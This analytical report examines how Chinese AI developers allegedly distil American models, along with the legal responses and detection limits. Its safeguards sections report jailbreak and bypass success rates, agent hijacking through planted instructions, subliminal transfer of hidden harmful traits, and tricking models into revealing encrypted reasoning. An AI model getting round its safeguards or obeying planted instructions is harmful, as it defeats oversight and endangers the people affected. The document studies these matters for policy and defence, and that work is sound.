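CNAS nevertheless thinks distillation is important to Chinese AI, and the NSA, CISA and FBI have called it the critical core of the accused companies' development. CNAS bases its view partly on the companies' behavior, since they compete in a brutal market and have gone to great lengths to get access to American models. If distillation weren't helping them, CNAS says, that effort "would be a remarkable strategic error".

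Distillation must benefit the companies that do it, but the benefit doesn't have to be large to justify the expense. A million reasoning traces from Claude would cost a few hundred thousand dollars at list prices, plus the trouble of getting around the access rules. A company that spends many millions on training would buy them for a modest improvement.

CNAS also points to the volume of data, citing Nathan Lambert's estimate that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, about 25 to 60 times the size of R1's fine-tuning set. But Lambert calls quantity a crude measure. Researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse, and working out how to use them is itself a research problem. Lambert wrote in February that distillation was fair for Anthropic to worry about but not a crucial factor in what the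 Chinese developers could do.

By the summer, Lambert thought distillation was becoming less important. Fine-tuning used to account for most of the improvement after pre-training, and reinforcement learning now accounts for much more of it. He expects distillation to help most when a developer enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where American models are far ahead on the CritPt benchmark. He also thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3, because of the dates.

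CNAS also argues that China has few companies like Scale AI, which pay experts to write training data for American developers, and takes this as a sign that Chinese developers get such data from American models. Beren agrees that they do but thinks they could manage without it. He argues that China has plenty of experts who could write the same data, and that companies there use models mainly to save money and trouble, as his own company, Zyphra, does. He expects that Chinese companies would lose some efficiency if they lost access, but would carry on.

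The two sides agree that a company that can't buy enough chips gets extra computing by paying for a closed model's API, because the provider's chips generate every response. Lambert says this is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips and getting them to work.

Moonshot's next model shows how much later training can add. According to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI made K3.1 Pro in October by giving K3 substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Moonshot credits its reinforcement learning, which fits Lambert's and Beren's view. But post-training usually also includes fine-tuning, and OpenAI and Anthropic both accuse Moonshot of collecting their models' reasoning that summer.

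Lambert and Beren are probably right that Chinese progress wouldn't stop without distillation, but using several times less computing could still save developers a lot of time. Suppose the computing behind the best models grows ten-fold each year, counting better methods as extra computing. Needing only a third of the computing would then save almost six months, so a lag of four months would become about ten if distillation ended. This probably overstates the effect, because developers have to run their own experiments and reinforcement learning either way.

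### The experiment nobody outside can run

In principle, there is a simple, direct way to measure the benefit of distillation. CNAS describes training a Chinese developer's model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without, and comparing the two models.

Outside analysts have neither the developer's starting model nor its private training data, and the distilled responses are scattered across the logs of several American companies. CNAS estimates that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars today, with the largest expected to pass $1 billion by 2027. A company like Moonshot has the model and the data, but it has little reason to spend that much or to publish a result that would amount to admitting to distillation.

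It would also be hard to keep other models' reasoning traces out of the second model's training data. The web is full of them, and open-weight models that may have learned from Claude are available to everyone. Beren mentions that Microsoft recently trained a model to reason without borrowed traces, but doubts that it removed them all from the training text. Any answer might also soon be out of date. CNAS notes that a closed model may help much less, or much more, when it grades 10,000-token solutions than when it grades 10-million-token ones.

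Smaller controlled experiments are affordable, and CNAS recommends them. They would show how the benefit changes with the size of the student and how it uses the teacher, but researchers would still have to extrapolate to models of K3's size.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

A student trained only to imitate its teacher can't surpass it, because perfect training would make the two behave identically. Developers rarely stop at imitation, though. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time. A developer who can check the answers can discard the wrong ones, and a student that learns perfectly from the rest will solve nearly all such problems. Filtering can't help with problems the teacher never solves, but reinforcement learning or a second teacher with different strengths might.

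Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was for a time better than the larger Opus, and Lambert attributes much of that to good distillation from versions of Opus.

Kimi K3 may be another example, if Anthropic is right that Moonshot mostly queried Opus. According to scaling01, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, though it beat Fable 5 on only 12. On Epoch AI's index, K3 scores 158, slightly above the 156 that Opus 4.7 had in May.

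Benchmarks that a developer chooses for its own model deserve some suspicion. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming, but CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 61% for Opus 4.8 on PortBench. K3 scored 32% on a test of writing software exploits, described below, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8 in an evaluation two weeks earlier. The two evaluations may not be fully comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other. K3 has probably surpassed its alleged teachers at some tasks but not others.

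A model that surpasses its teacher can still trail the field, because the teacher's developer keeps working on newer models. By the time K3 was competing with Opus 4.8, Anthropic was selling Fable. Epoch AI argues that distillation and borrowed methods mainly help a developer catch up, and that it would need better ideas of its own or more computing power to overtake.

### Refusals and filters

Anthropic warns that student models distilled without authorisation are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is certainly true of the filters on a provider's servers, which a student can't learn.

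A student model can learn to refuse because refusals are text, which it can imitate like any other output. Gudibande and colleagues found that their copies became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because the copies learned to decline as ChatGPT does. But a distiller who wants programming traces will collect few refusals and has good reason to delete them. Fine-tuning on harmless text can also weaken a model's existing refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) found this with several ordinary datasets, including Alpaca's.

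A student's refusals therefore depend mostly on whether its own developer trains them in, and the results vary. In September 2025, NIST reported in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the most secure of three DeepSeek models answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when they were worded with a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around refusals. The American models answered 8%. Agents running on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their working material.

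GLM-5.2 did better nine months later. CAISI found that it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, and that jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of the publicly known methods for hijacking agents worked on it. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models. However, it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits but stated no bad intent.

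UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute) and CAISI found that K3 didn't refuse such work either (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3.1 Pro looks much safer, but only when asked directly. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that it complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% once they used a simple bypass.

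None of these evaluations compares a distilled model with an otherwise identical one that wasn't distilled, so they can't show that distillation caused the weaknesses. GLM-5.2 fits that explanation poorly. It had better safeguards than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, yet Anthropic accuses its developer, Z.ai, of distilling Claude, and it is one of the two models in which Panfilov and colleagues found signs of Opus's reasoning style. Z.ai may have trained it to be cautious, or it may have learned some of that caution from Claude.

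All these results understate the risk for a model with published weights. CAISI tested only cleverly worded requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

### Traits that pass unseen

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can also inherit its teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits. They told a model to love owls and had it write long lists of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. A teacher with harmful tendencies also passed them on through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

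The effect mostly disappeared when the student came from a different base model. The researchers explain this by proving that when teacher and student start from the same weights, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. Models with unrelated weights lack this connection.

Moonshot trained K3 from its own base model, so K3 is unlikely to have absorbed Claude's values, good or bad, from code Claude wrote. Anything K3 did learn from Claude probably came from the visible content of the text. Subliminal learning matters more for a company that trains new versions of a model on the outputs of old ones. If the old version has a hidden flaw, reading the data may not reveal it.

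### Dangerous abilities

A copy may also be less dangerous than its teacher if the provider's filters keep some abilities out of the responses. K3's hacking results looked like an example of this.

UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, while the best American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models achieved the most serious result, running any code they chose on the target, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, which the two institutes took as evidence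 that it could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself.

The Decoder suggests that K3 was weak here because it had learned mainly from Claude. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so K3 would have learned programming from Claude's responses without the most dangerous parts. The institutes tested the American models with those filters off, so they measured abilities that a distiller could hardly have copied.

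GLM-5.2 doesn't fit the reasonable idea that distilled models lag further behind the frontier in hacking than in general ability. Anthropic accuses the model's developer of distilling Claude, yet CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older in hacking and one six months older in general ability. Across open-weight models, though, hacking does seem to lag further behind. Epoch AI put the hacking lag at six to seven months in October 2026, compared with its overall figure of four months in May.

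Moonshot made up most of what K3 lacked within about three months. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks in the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while an early version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%. If Claude's filters had kept this ability out of K3, they delayed Moonshot only briefly.

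Moonshot didn't release that version. It trained another with general programming but without cyber-related data or reinforcement learning tasks, and this one solved 81%. The company said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

The cut doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over K3, presumably because finding and exploiting flaws depends heavily on understanding code. A developer can't remove much more of this skill without making the model worse at programming, which is what most customers want it for.

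Removing the data protects against jailbreaks better than training a model to refuse, because a jailbreak can't bring out a technique the model never learned. Someone with the weights could still fine-tune the model on their own hacking material, and a model that already solves 81% of the tasks may not need much of it.

Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks. The full version of K3.1 Pro would have been better at hacking than V4.1-Flash, but the version Moonshot released is slightly worse.

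## Do terms of service and the law stop it?

A provider that catches a competitor training on its model's answers can first invoke its contract. In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models and from extracting data by automated means other than the API. Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using Claude to build a competing product, including by training a competing model, and from reselling access without approval. Google's terms for the Gemini API barred customers from developing competing models and from trying to extract or replicate the underlying model.

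All three companies sell access only in listed countries, and mainland China isn't on any of the lists. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese developer therefore breaks Anthropic's terms by opening an account, whatever it does with the answers.

It is less clear what counts as a competing model. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert describes a developer that uses a GPT model to write a first batch of data, then trains a small model on it to turn PDFs into clean text. The developer runs the small model over a huge number of documents and trains another model from scratch on the result. Lambert says it is a grey area whether that final model is distilled from GPT, and that providers have largely not enforced the ban. Before the recent Chinese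 cases, he knew of only one prominent instance of a provider restricting a company's accounts.

### Who is bound, and to what

A provider can quickly close the account of a developer that distills its model. To recover damages, it has to sue for breach of contract and prove its loss, which is hard when the developer has paid for every token. The provider would have to show that it lost customers to the student model because of the distilled answers. It could instead ask a court to order the developer to stop, but a developer in Beijing with no business in the US could ignore the order. Alibaba would find that harder because its shares trade in New York.

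A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone without an OpenAI account who downloads shared ChatGPT conversations, like the ones Vicuna was trained on, has no agreement with OpenAI. Similarly, a developer that trains on an open-weight model distilled from Claude has a license from that model's maker but no agreement with Anthropic. CNAS expects this to happen in China, where one company's gains from an American model become available to all the others once it publishes its own model.

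Terms of service are harder to enforce when a developer goes through a reseller. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of "transfer stations", which pass on requests from customers in China. The reseller opens the account and breaks the terms. American law lets a provider sue someone who knowingly induces another party to break a contract, so a developer that hires a reseller for distillation could still be liable. But the provider would have to prove what the developer knew and intended, and the best evidence is probably in the reseller's records, which may also be abroad.

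### Copyright

Copyright would bind third parties as well as customers, but the providers probably have no copyright in the outputs. American copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a computer-generated picture. A customer who edits an answer may own the edits, but the provider doesn't. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also give the customer any rights the company has in the output.

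Even if copyright protected the outputs, a distiller could argue that training on them is fair use. Anthropic made that argument about books in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and in June 2025 a federal judge accepted it for the training, though not for the library of pirated copies Anthropic had kept. A distiller might have a weaker case, because it is building a direct competitor. Earlier in 2025, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, another judge rejected fair use for a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on a rival's material.

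### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law fits the hidden reasoning trace better than the visible answer. The provider has to show that it took reasonable steps to keep the information secret and that the defendant got it by improper means, such as deception. An answer isn't secret from the customer who bought it, but providers encrypt the reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic both accuse Moonshot of getting a model to decode it in a second conversation. That tactic looks more like deception than like the ordinary reverse engineering that the law allows.

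A provider could also argue that the law protects its model's visible answers from being collected in bulk. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes could amount to stealing the database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. The analogy is imperfect because enough quotes reproduce part of the database, while distillation doesn't reproduce the teacher's weights.

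The provider would also need to show that the competitor trained its model on the outputs. 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, identifies this as the main obstacle under American trade-secret law. Tests that outsiders can run on a finished model seldom provide enough proof.

### Computer misuse and fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people allowed to see information don't break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who trains on the answers has therefore probably only broken a contract. A developer that uses stolen credentials, or returns under a new name after a ban, faces more legal risk. The obstacle to enforcement in those cases is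 mostly practical, since American authorities can hardly prosecute people overseas, as 虎嗅网 notes.

Fraud seems the most natural charge against someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names. The federal wire fraud law covers lies told to obtain money or property. It may not matter that the distiller paid, because the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that prosecutors don't have to show that the victim lost money. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that a model's answers count as property. They would also have to connect the lies to the distiller, which could be difficult because a reseller may have invented the names on its own.

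None of these claims would bring back weights that a developer had already published.

### The missing lawsuits

No provider appears to have sued anyone over distillation. Chen and Zhang report a Chinese expert's complaint that Anthropic is using litigation to protect a monopoly, but they don't name a lawsuit. Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes what is probably the closest case, a dispute between two legal research companies. Fastcase alleges that Alexi licensed Fastcase's case law database and then breached the license by using the data to train a competing AI product. Alexi has denied wrongdoing. That dispute is much simpler than one over distillation, because Fastcase knows who signed its license and what data it provided.

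Distance can't be the only reason for the lack of lawsuits, because American companies distil from each other too. During the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had ever distilled from OpenAI. According to Interconnects, Musk replied that AI companies generally do this to one another and, when pressed for a yes, said "Partly". OpenAI had an admission from the head of an American competitor it could easily sue. It may have thought the damages too hard to prove, or not wanted xAI's lawyers looking through its own training data.

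### What the US government has done

NSTM-4, the White House memorandum that Kratsios signed on 23 April 2026, is addressed to the heads of executive departments and agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports that the administration promised to help American developers detect distillation and to encourage them to share more information. It also said it would work out with the industry how to hold the perpetrators accountable. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, from a think tank that wants stronger action, argues that the memo needs specific accountability mechanisms and a link to chip policy. The memo by itself changes little for a developer in China, except that American companies may get better at spotting that developer's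 accounts.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would go further. Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced it in the House on 15 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The full House does not appear to have voted on it since. In mid-November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. The bill will lapse if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

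As written before the committee's amendments, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would require the State Department to find out within 180 days which foreign organisations had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, and who had sold them accounts. The department would publish the attackers' names, and the president could freeze their property in the US and ban Americans from doing business with them.

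A committee of officials would also vote on whether to put offenders on the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that need a license to receive American goods and technology. The vote would cover only attacks that occur after the department completes its first assessment. Under this wording, the campaigns alleged so far could lead to frozen assets but would not require a vote on listing.

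In *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expected that under the amended bill the agencies would need the equivalent of five more full-time staff, and very few additional people and entities would face penalties under export and sanctions law.

The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025 over alleged help to China's military. Z.ai still released GLM-5.2 and, if Anthropic is right, distilled Claude on a large scale in the summer of 2026. A listing makes it harder to buy American hardware, which Chinese developers already struggle to get, but it doesn't stop a reseller from opening an account. Freezing assets would hurt a company like Alibaba, which has investors and customers abroad, more than one that works almost entirely inside China.

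The government has also hesitated to use the powers it already has. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a panel of officials had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, but the administration was holding back to avoid friction with Beijing. The grounds were DeepSeek's alleged support for China's military and intelligence services, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). Zhou (2026) noted in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

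The most effective measure so far targets computing power rather than distillation. Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has restricted Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing on advanced American chips in overseas data centres by requiring licenses. People familiar with Moonshot's plans expect the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule could also delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, until 2027. One of the anonymous sources said that providers' safeguards against distillation had already delayed that model, which would be a success for technical defences rather than the law.

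A second House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, dates from October. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack. The standards would be for American companies, so they would affect foreign developers only if providers followed them and they worked.

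### "Theft", "attack" or normal practice?

Anthropic said in February that the three Chinese developers had worked to "illicitly extract" results from Claude and had violated its terms, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Kratsios accused foreign actors of trying to "steal American AI", according to Ticong's *White House Says China-Linked Actors Tried to ‘Steal American AI’* (2026). The companies and the government object that these developers lied about who and where they were, tricked models into revealing hidden reasoning, and used the results to compete with the company that had paid for the original research. They do not object to distillation itself.

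Lambert agrees that providers should be able to stop people from extracting information the providers meant to hide. But in Interconnects, he argues that calling this a "distillation attack" will make people think of all distillation as borderline criminal, and proposes "jailbreaking" or "abuse" instead. He writes that most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini in some form, and that his own institute's Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models.

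Lambert also fears how Congress might respond to distillation. A law could make it legally risky to use a Chinese model whose developer had distilled from Claude, though it probably wouldn't ban open models outright. American academics and small companies depend on such models, and he thinks replacements would take at least six months to build and win users. He expects the Chinese companies to keep distilling anyway.

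It is awkward for providers to call distillation "theft" because they have been accused of theft themselves. In December 2025, a group of writers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Perplexity for training on pirated books, which they called a "deliberate act of theft", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025). The owners of 274 songs that Elvis Presley recorded want nearly $50 million from Anthropic over lyrics, as reported in Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*. A company that defends its right to train on other people's books without permission can't easily claim that training on its model's answers is theft in itself. These lawsuits don't excuse the use of fake accounts, and a provider has a much stronger case when it objects only to that deception.

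China's complaint of a double standard rests on a similar point. In July, after reports that US officials were considering sanctions, China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of "AI hegemony" and said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry is right that American companies have done this; Lambert says Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models. But anyone can download those models, so Nvidia didn't need a false identity to use them. The ministry also claimed that the US accusations have no legal basis, which is fair about distillation alone but goes too far when the accusations involve false identities and stolen reasoning.

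People who accept that China depends on distillation still disagree about what follows. Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that China could trail the US for 5 to 10% of the cost, save its money, and leap ahead when the American market falters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Kevin Xu, an investor whom Lambert quotes, extends Bessent's view, arguing that if the US cuts Chinese developers off, they may learn the techniques they need to take the lead.

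The text of H.R. 8283 gives some support to Lambert's worry about definitions. As introduced, the bill would treat training on a closed model's outputs as an attack if the developer used false credentials, got around access controls, or merely broke terms that forbid such training. A French start-up that trained a small chatbot on GPT's answers, using its own name and credit card, could end up on the same public list as a company with 25,000 fake accounts. The list is only for foreigners, so it would not include an American start-up that did the same.

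*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a report from Taiwan, describes critics who want Congress to limit the list to those who commit both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. Requiring both would leave out the French start-up but still cover the campaigns that Anthropic describes. The critics also want a summary of the evidence published for each name on the list.

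## Why do rate limits, account checks and detection let so much through?

A provider can refuse a request without going to court. A rate limit caps how much one account can use in a minute or a day, and a regional block rejects customers who appear to be in an unsupported country. Identity checks establish who is opening an account and who is paying for it. Classifiers flag requests that resemble distillation. Providers also tell one another what they find.

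Anthropic uses all of these. By its own count, four Chinese developers still sent Claude about 190 million requests between May and July 2026.

### Rate limits and the average account

The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February came from about 24,000 accounts, or roughly 670 each on average. Anthropic didn't say how long the exchanges took place over, but over three months that would be about seven a day per account.

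SCSP reports that the 28.8 million exchanges alleged against Alibaba in Anthropic's June letter came from almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days. That is 640,000 exchanges a day, but each account averaged only about 26. The rate was even lower in the campaign that OpenAI reported. At its measured peak, 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts in two days, or two a day each.

There is no good public figure for how much an ordinary programmer uses these models, so this estimate uses assumed numbers. A programming agent sends the model a new request each time it reads a file, makes an edit or runs a test. If a programmer gives it ten tasks a day and each takes 30 requests, the agent sends 300 requests a day, more than ten times the average for Alibaba's alleged accounts.

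The table shows what various daily caps would do to a distiller that wants 640,000 exchanges a day, and to this programmer.

| Daily cap per account | Accounts the distiller needs | Share of the programmer's requests allowed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 640 | 100% |
| 300 | 2,100 | 100% |
| 100 | 6,400 | 33% |
| 26 | 25,000 | 9% |
| 10 | 64,000 | 3% |

With 25,000 accounts, Alibaba could have stayed under any daily cap of 26 or more requests per account by spreading its requests evenly. A cap of 10 would have forced it to find another 39,000 accounts, but would also have stopped the programmer's agent a third of the way through its first task of the day.

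Capping tokens instead of requests has the same problem. If each of the 26 exchanges produced 10,000 tokens, the account would generate 260,000 a day. The programmer's agent would generate 300,000 even if its responses averaged 1,000 tokens.

Some accounts were used much more heavily than these averages. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If that means 500, they averaged 6,800 each, ten times the overall average. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. They advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use the maximum, subscriptions used far more than their price would justify, and single accounts with the traffic of a whole company. These checks should catch careless distillers, but they would miss an account that sends 26 requests a day.

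### Regional blocks, identity checks and resellers

A provider enforcing a regional block judges where a customer is mainly from the network address and billing details. Resellers known as transfer stations hide both. CNAS found signs that their servers are concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore. Blocking whole networks there would cut off legitimate businesses that use the same infrastructure, and the resellers replace blocked servers faster than anyone can update the blocklists.

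Most of the resellers' customers may have nothing to do with distillation. CNAS describes a broad market of Chinese programmers, researchers and others who want a model they can't buy directly, and says the top reseller of Claude access has completed over 50,000 transactions. The regional blocks helped create this market, and distillers can now hide their requests among those of other customers. Anthropic describes one reseller's network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated requests.

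Stricter identity checks make accounts harder to get. Anthropic says it has tightened verification for its student, security research and start-up programmes because fraudsters exploited them most often. A check at sign-up identifies the person who opens the account, but someone else may use it later, for example after a reseller buys access.

Resellers budget for bans. One that claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients lists a "ban cost" alongside its ordinary expenses, according to CNAS. Suppose an account costs $10 to set up and lasts for 670 exchanges before the provider closes it. That adds 1.5 cents to each exchange, compared with the 20 cents that a 5,000-token trace from Claude Fable 5.2 costs at list price. If better checks raised the cost of an account to $100, the account would add 15 cents to each exchange, which a distiller would notice but could probably afford.

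Providers can also sue resellers. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. Customers had used the service to make sexual deepfakes. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. CNAS cites the case to show how hard enforcement is, since operators often work from places with weak law enforcement and can start again under a new company name.

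### Who sees what

CNAS sorts the evidence of distillation into four kinds of signal:

- Prompt signals are what the customer asks for and what the model answers.
- Identity signals include the account's name, age and payment method.
- Network signals show where the request comes from.
- Behavioral signals emerge over time, such as volume, repeated templates, or a sudden move to a new model on its release.

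A developer that sells directly to a customer sees all four. The table shows how much of this reaches the company running the model when a customer goes through someone else. A token mixer is a service or program that gives customers one interface to many companies' models.

| Route | Prompts | Identity | Network | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Visible | Customer's account | Customer's | Everything sent to this company |
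| Commercial token mixer | Visible | Mixer's account | Mixer's | A fragment, mixed with other customers |
| Token mixer on the customer's own machines | Visible | Customer's, unless disguised | Customer's, unless disguised | A fragment |
| Transfer station | Visible | Someone else's, or false | Reseller's | Mixed with ordinary requests |

The company running the model is often not the one that trained it. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or none of it. Amazon promises that "users' inputs and model outputs are not shared with any model providers". Businesses with confidential data have good reason to want that promise, and Amazon can't easily make an exception for customers it hasn't yet identified as suspicious.

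Cloud companies also have less reason than model developers to look for distillation. A developer loses its advantage if a rival copies its model, whereas Amazon, Google and Microsoft make money from hosting other companies' models. Their platforms even offer models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

Commercial token mixers such as OpenRouter let honest developers switch to another model when one is down or too expensive. But to the company running the model, every request appears to come from OpenRouter. The mixer has records that would identify the customer, but CNAS says it has no obligation to share them. OpenRouter offers a setting that limits requests to models whose makers permit distillation, but customers have to turn it on, so a determined distiller can leave it off.

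No intermediary can hide the prompt from the provider, because the model has to read it, but a single prompt is weak evidence of distillation. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, lists the common ways to extract a model's abilities, such as asking it to explain its reasoning, criticise someone else's or grade answers. It warns that people also do all of these for innocent reasons, as a teacher might when using a model to grade homework.

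Anthropic published an example prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning". A consultant might write the same prompt for ordinary work. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. If a distiller divides those requests among Anthropic, Amazon and Google, each company sees only part of the pattern.

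### Why providers can't simply pool their records

The companies could see more of the pattern by pooling what they know, and they have started to. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about model flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Threats can include suspected attackers and their methods, so the category fits distillation reasonably well. The agreement is voluntary, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*.

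In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced that they would use the Forum to detect and report Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* says the companies were already sharing information. OpenAI later shared what it had learned from the July campaign, including that other companies' models had the same flaw.

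But antitrust law makes the companies cautious because it restricts agreements between competitors. If three of the largest providers jointly decided whom to refuse, the result could look like a boycott. Sharing technical evidence and letting each company decide for itself is safer. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats should not raise antitrust concerns, and Congress passed an exemption the next year. CNAS points out that distillation doesn't clearly qualify, because a distiller abuses a service that is for sale rather than breaking into a system.

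A second law, the Stored Communications Act, restricts what providers may disclose about their customers' messages and records. It has an exception for protecting the provider's own rights or property, but nobody has settled whether that exception covers routine sharing across an industry.

CNAS wants the two agencies to issue guidance saying that companies may share signals that don't reveal what customers wrote. It suggests sharing hashes, short codes computed from a text. Two companies that received the same prompt would get the same code, so they could discover the match without showing each other the prompt. Technology companies already use such a system to find copies of terrorist material. Ordinary hashes would be less effective here, because changing one word in a prompt changes the code, and Anthropic describes variations of a prompt, not exact copies. Matching payment details or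 network addresses may be more useful.

The Forum's membership also has gaps. xAI wasn't a member when CNAS published its paper in June, and CNAS recommended adding token mixers such as OpenRouter as well. American intelligence agencies might be able to tell the companies some things they can't find out themselves, such as who is behind a reseller.

### A good classifier and ten million customers

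A classifier that uses all four signals still makes mistakes, and honest customers far outnumber distillers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers. Its classifier catches 99% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 24,750 distillers and 99,750 honest customers, so about four out of five flagged accounts belong to honest customers.

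In general, the probability that a flagged account belongs to a distiller is:

$$P = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Here $b$ is the share of accounts that belong to distillers (0.0025 in the example), $s$ is the share of distiller accounts that the classifier catches, and $f$ is the share of honest accounts that it wrongly flags. Cutting $f$ from 1% to 0.1% raises the probability that a flagged account belongs to a distiller from 20% to 71%, but a provider that closed every flagged account would still close nearly 10,000 honest ones.

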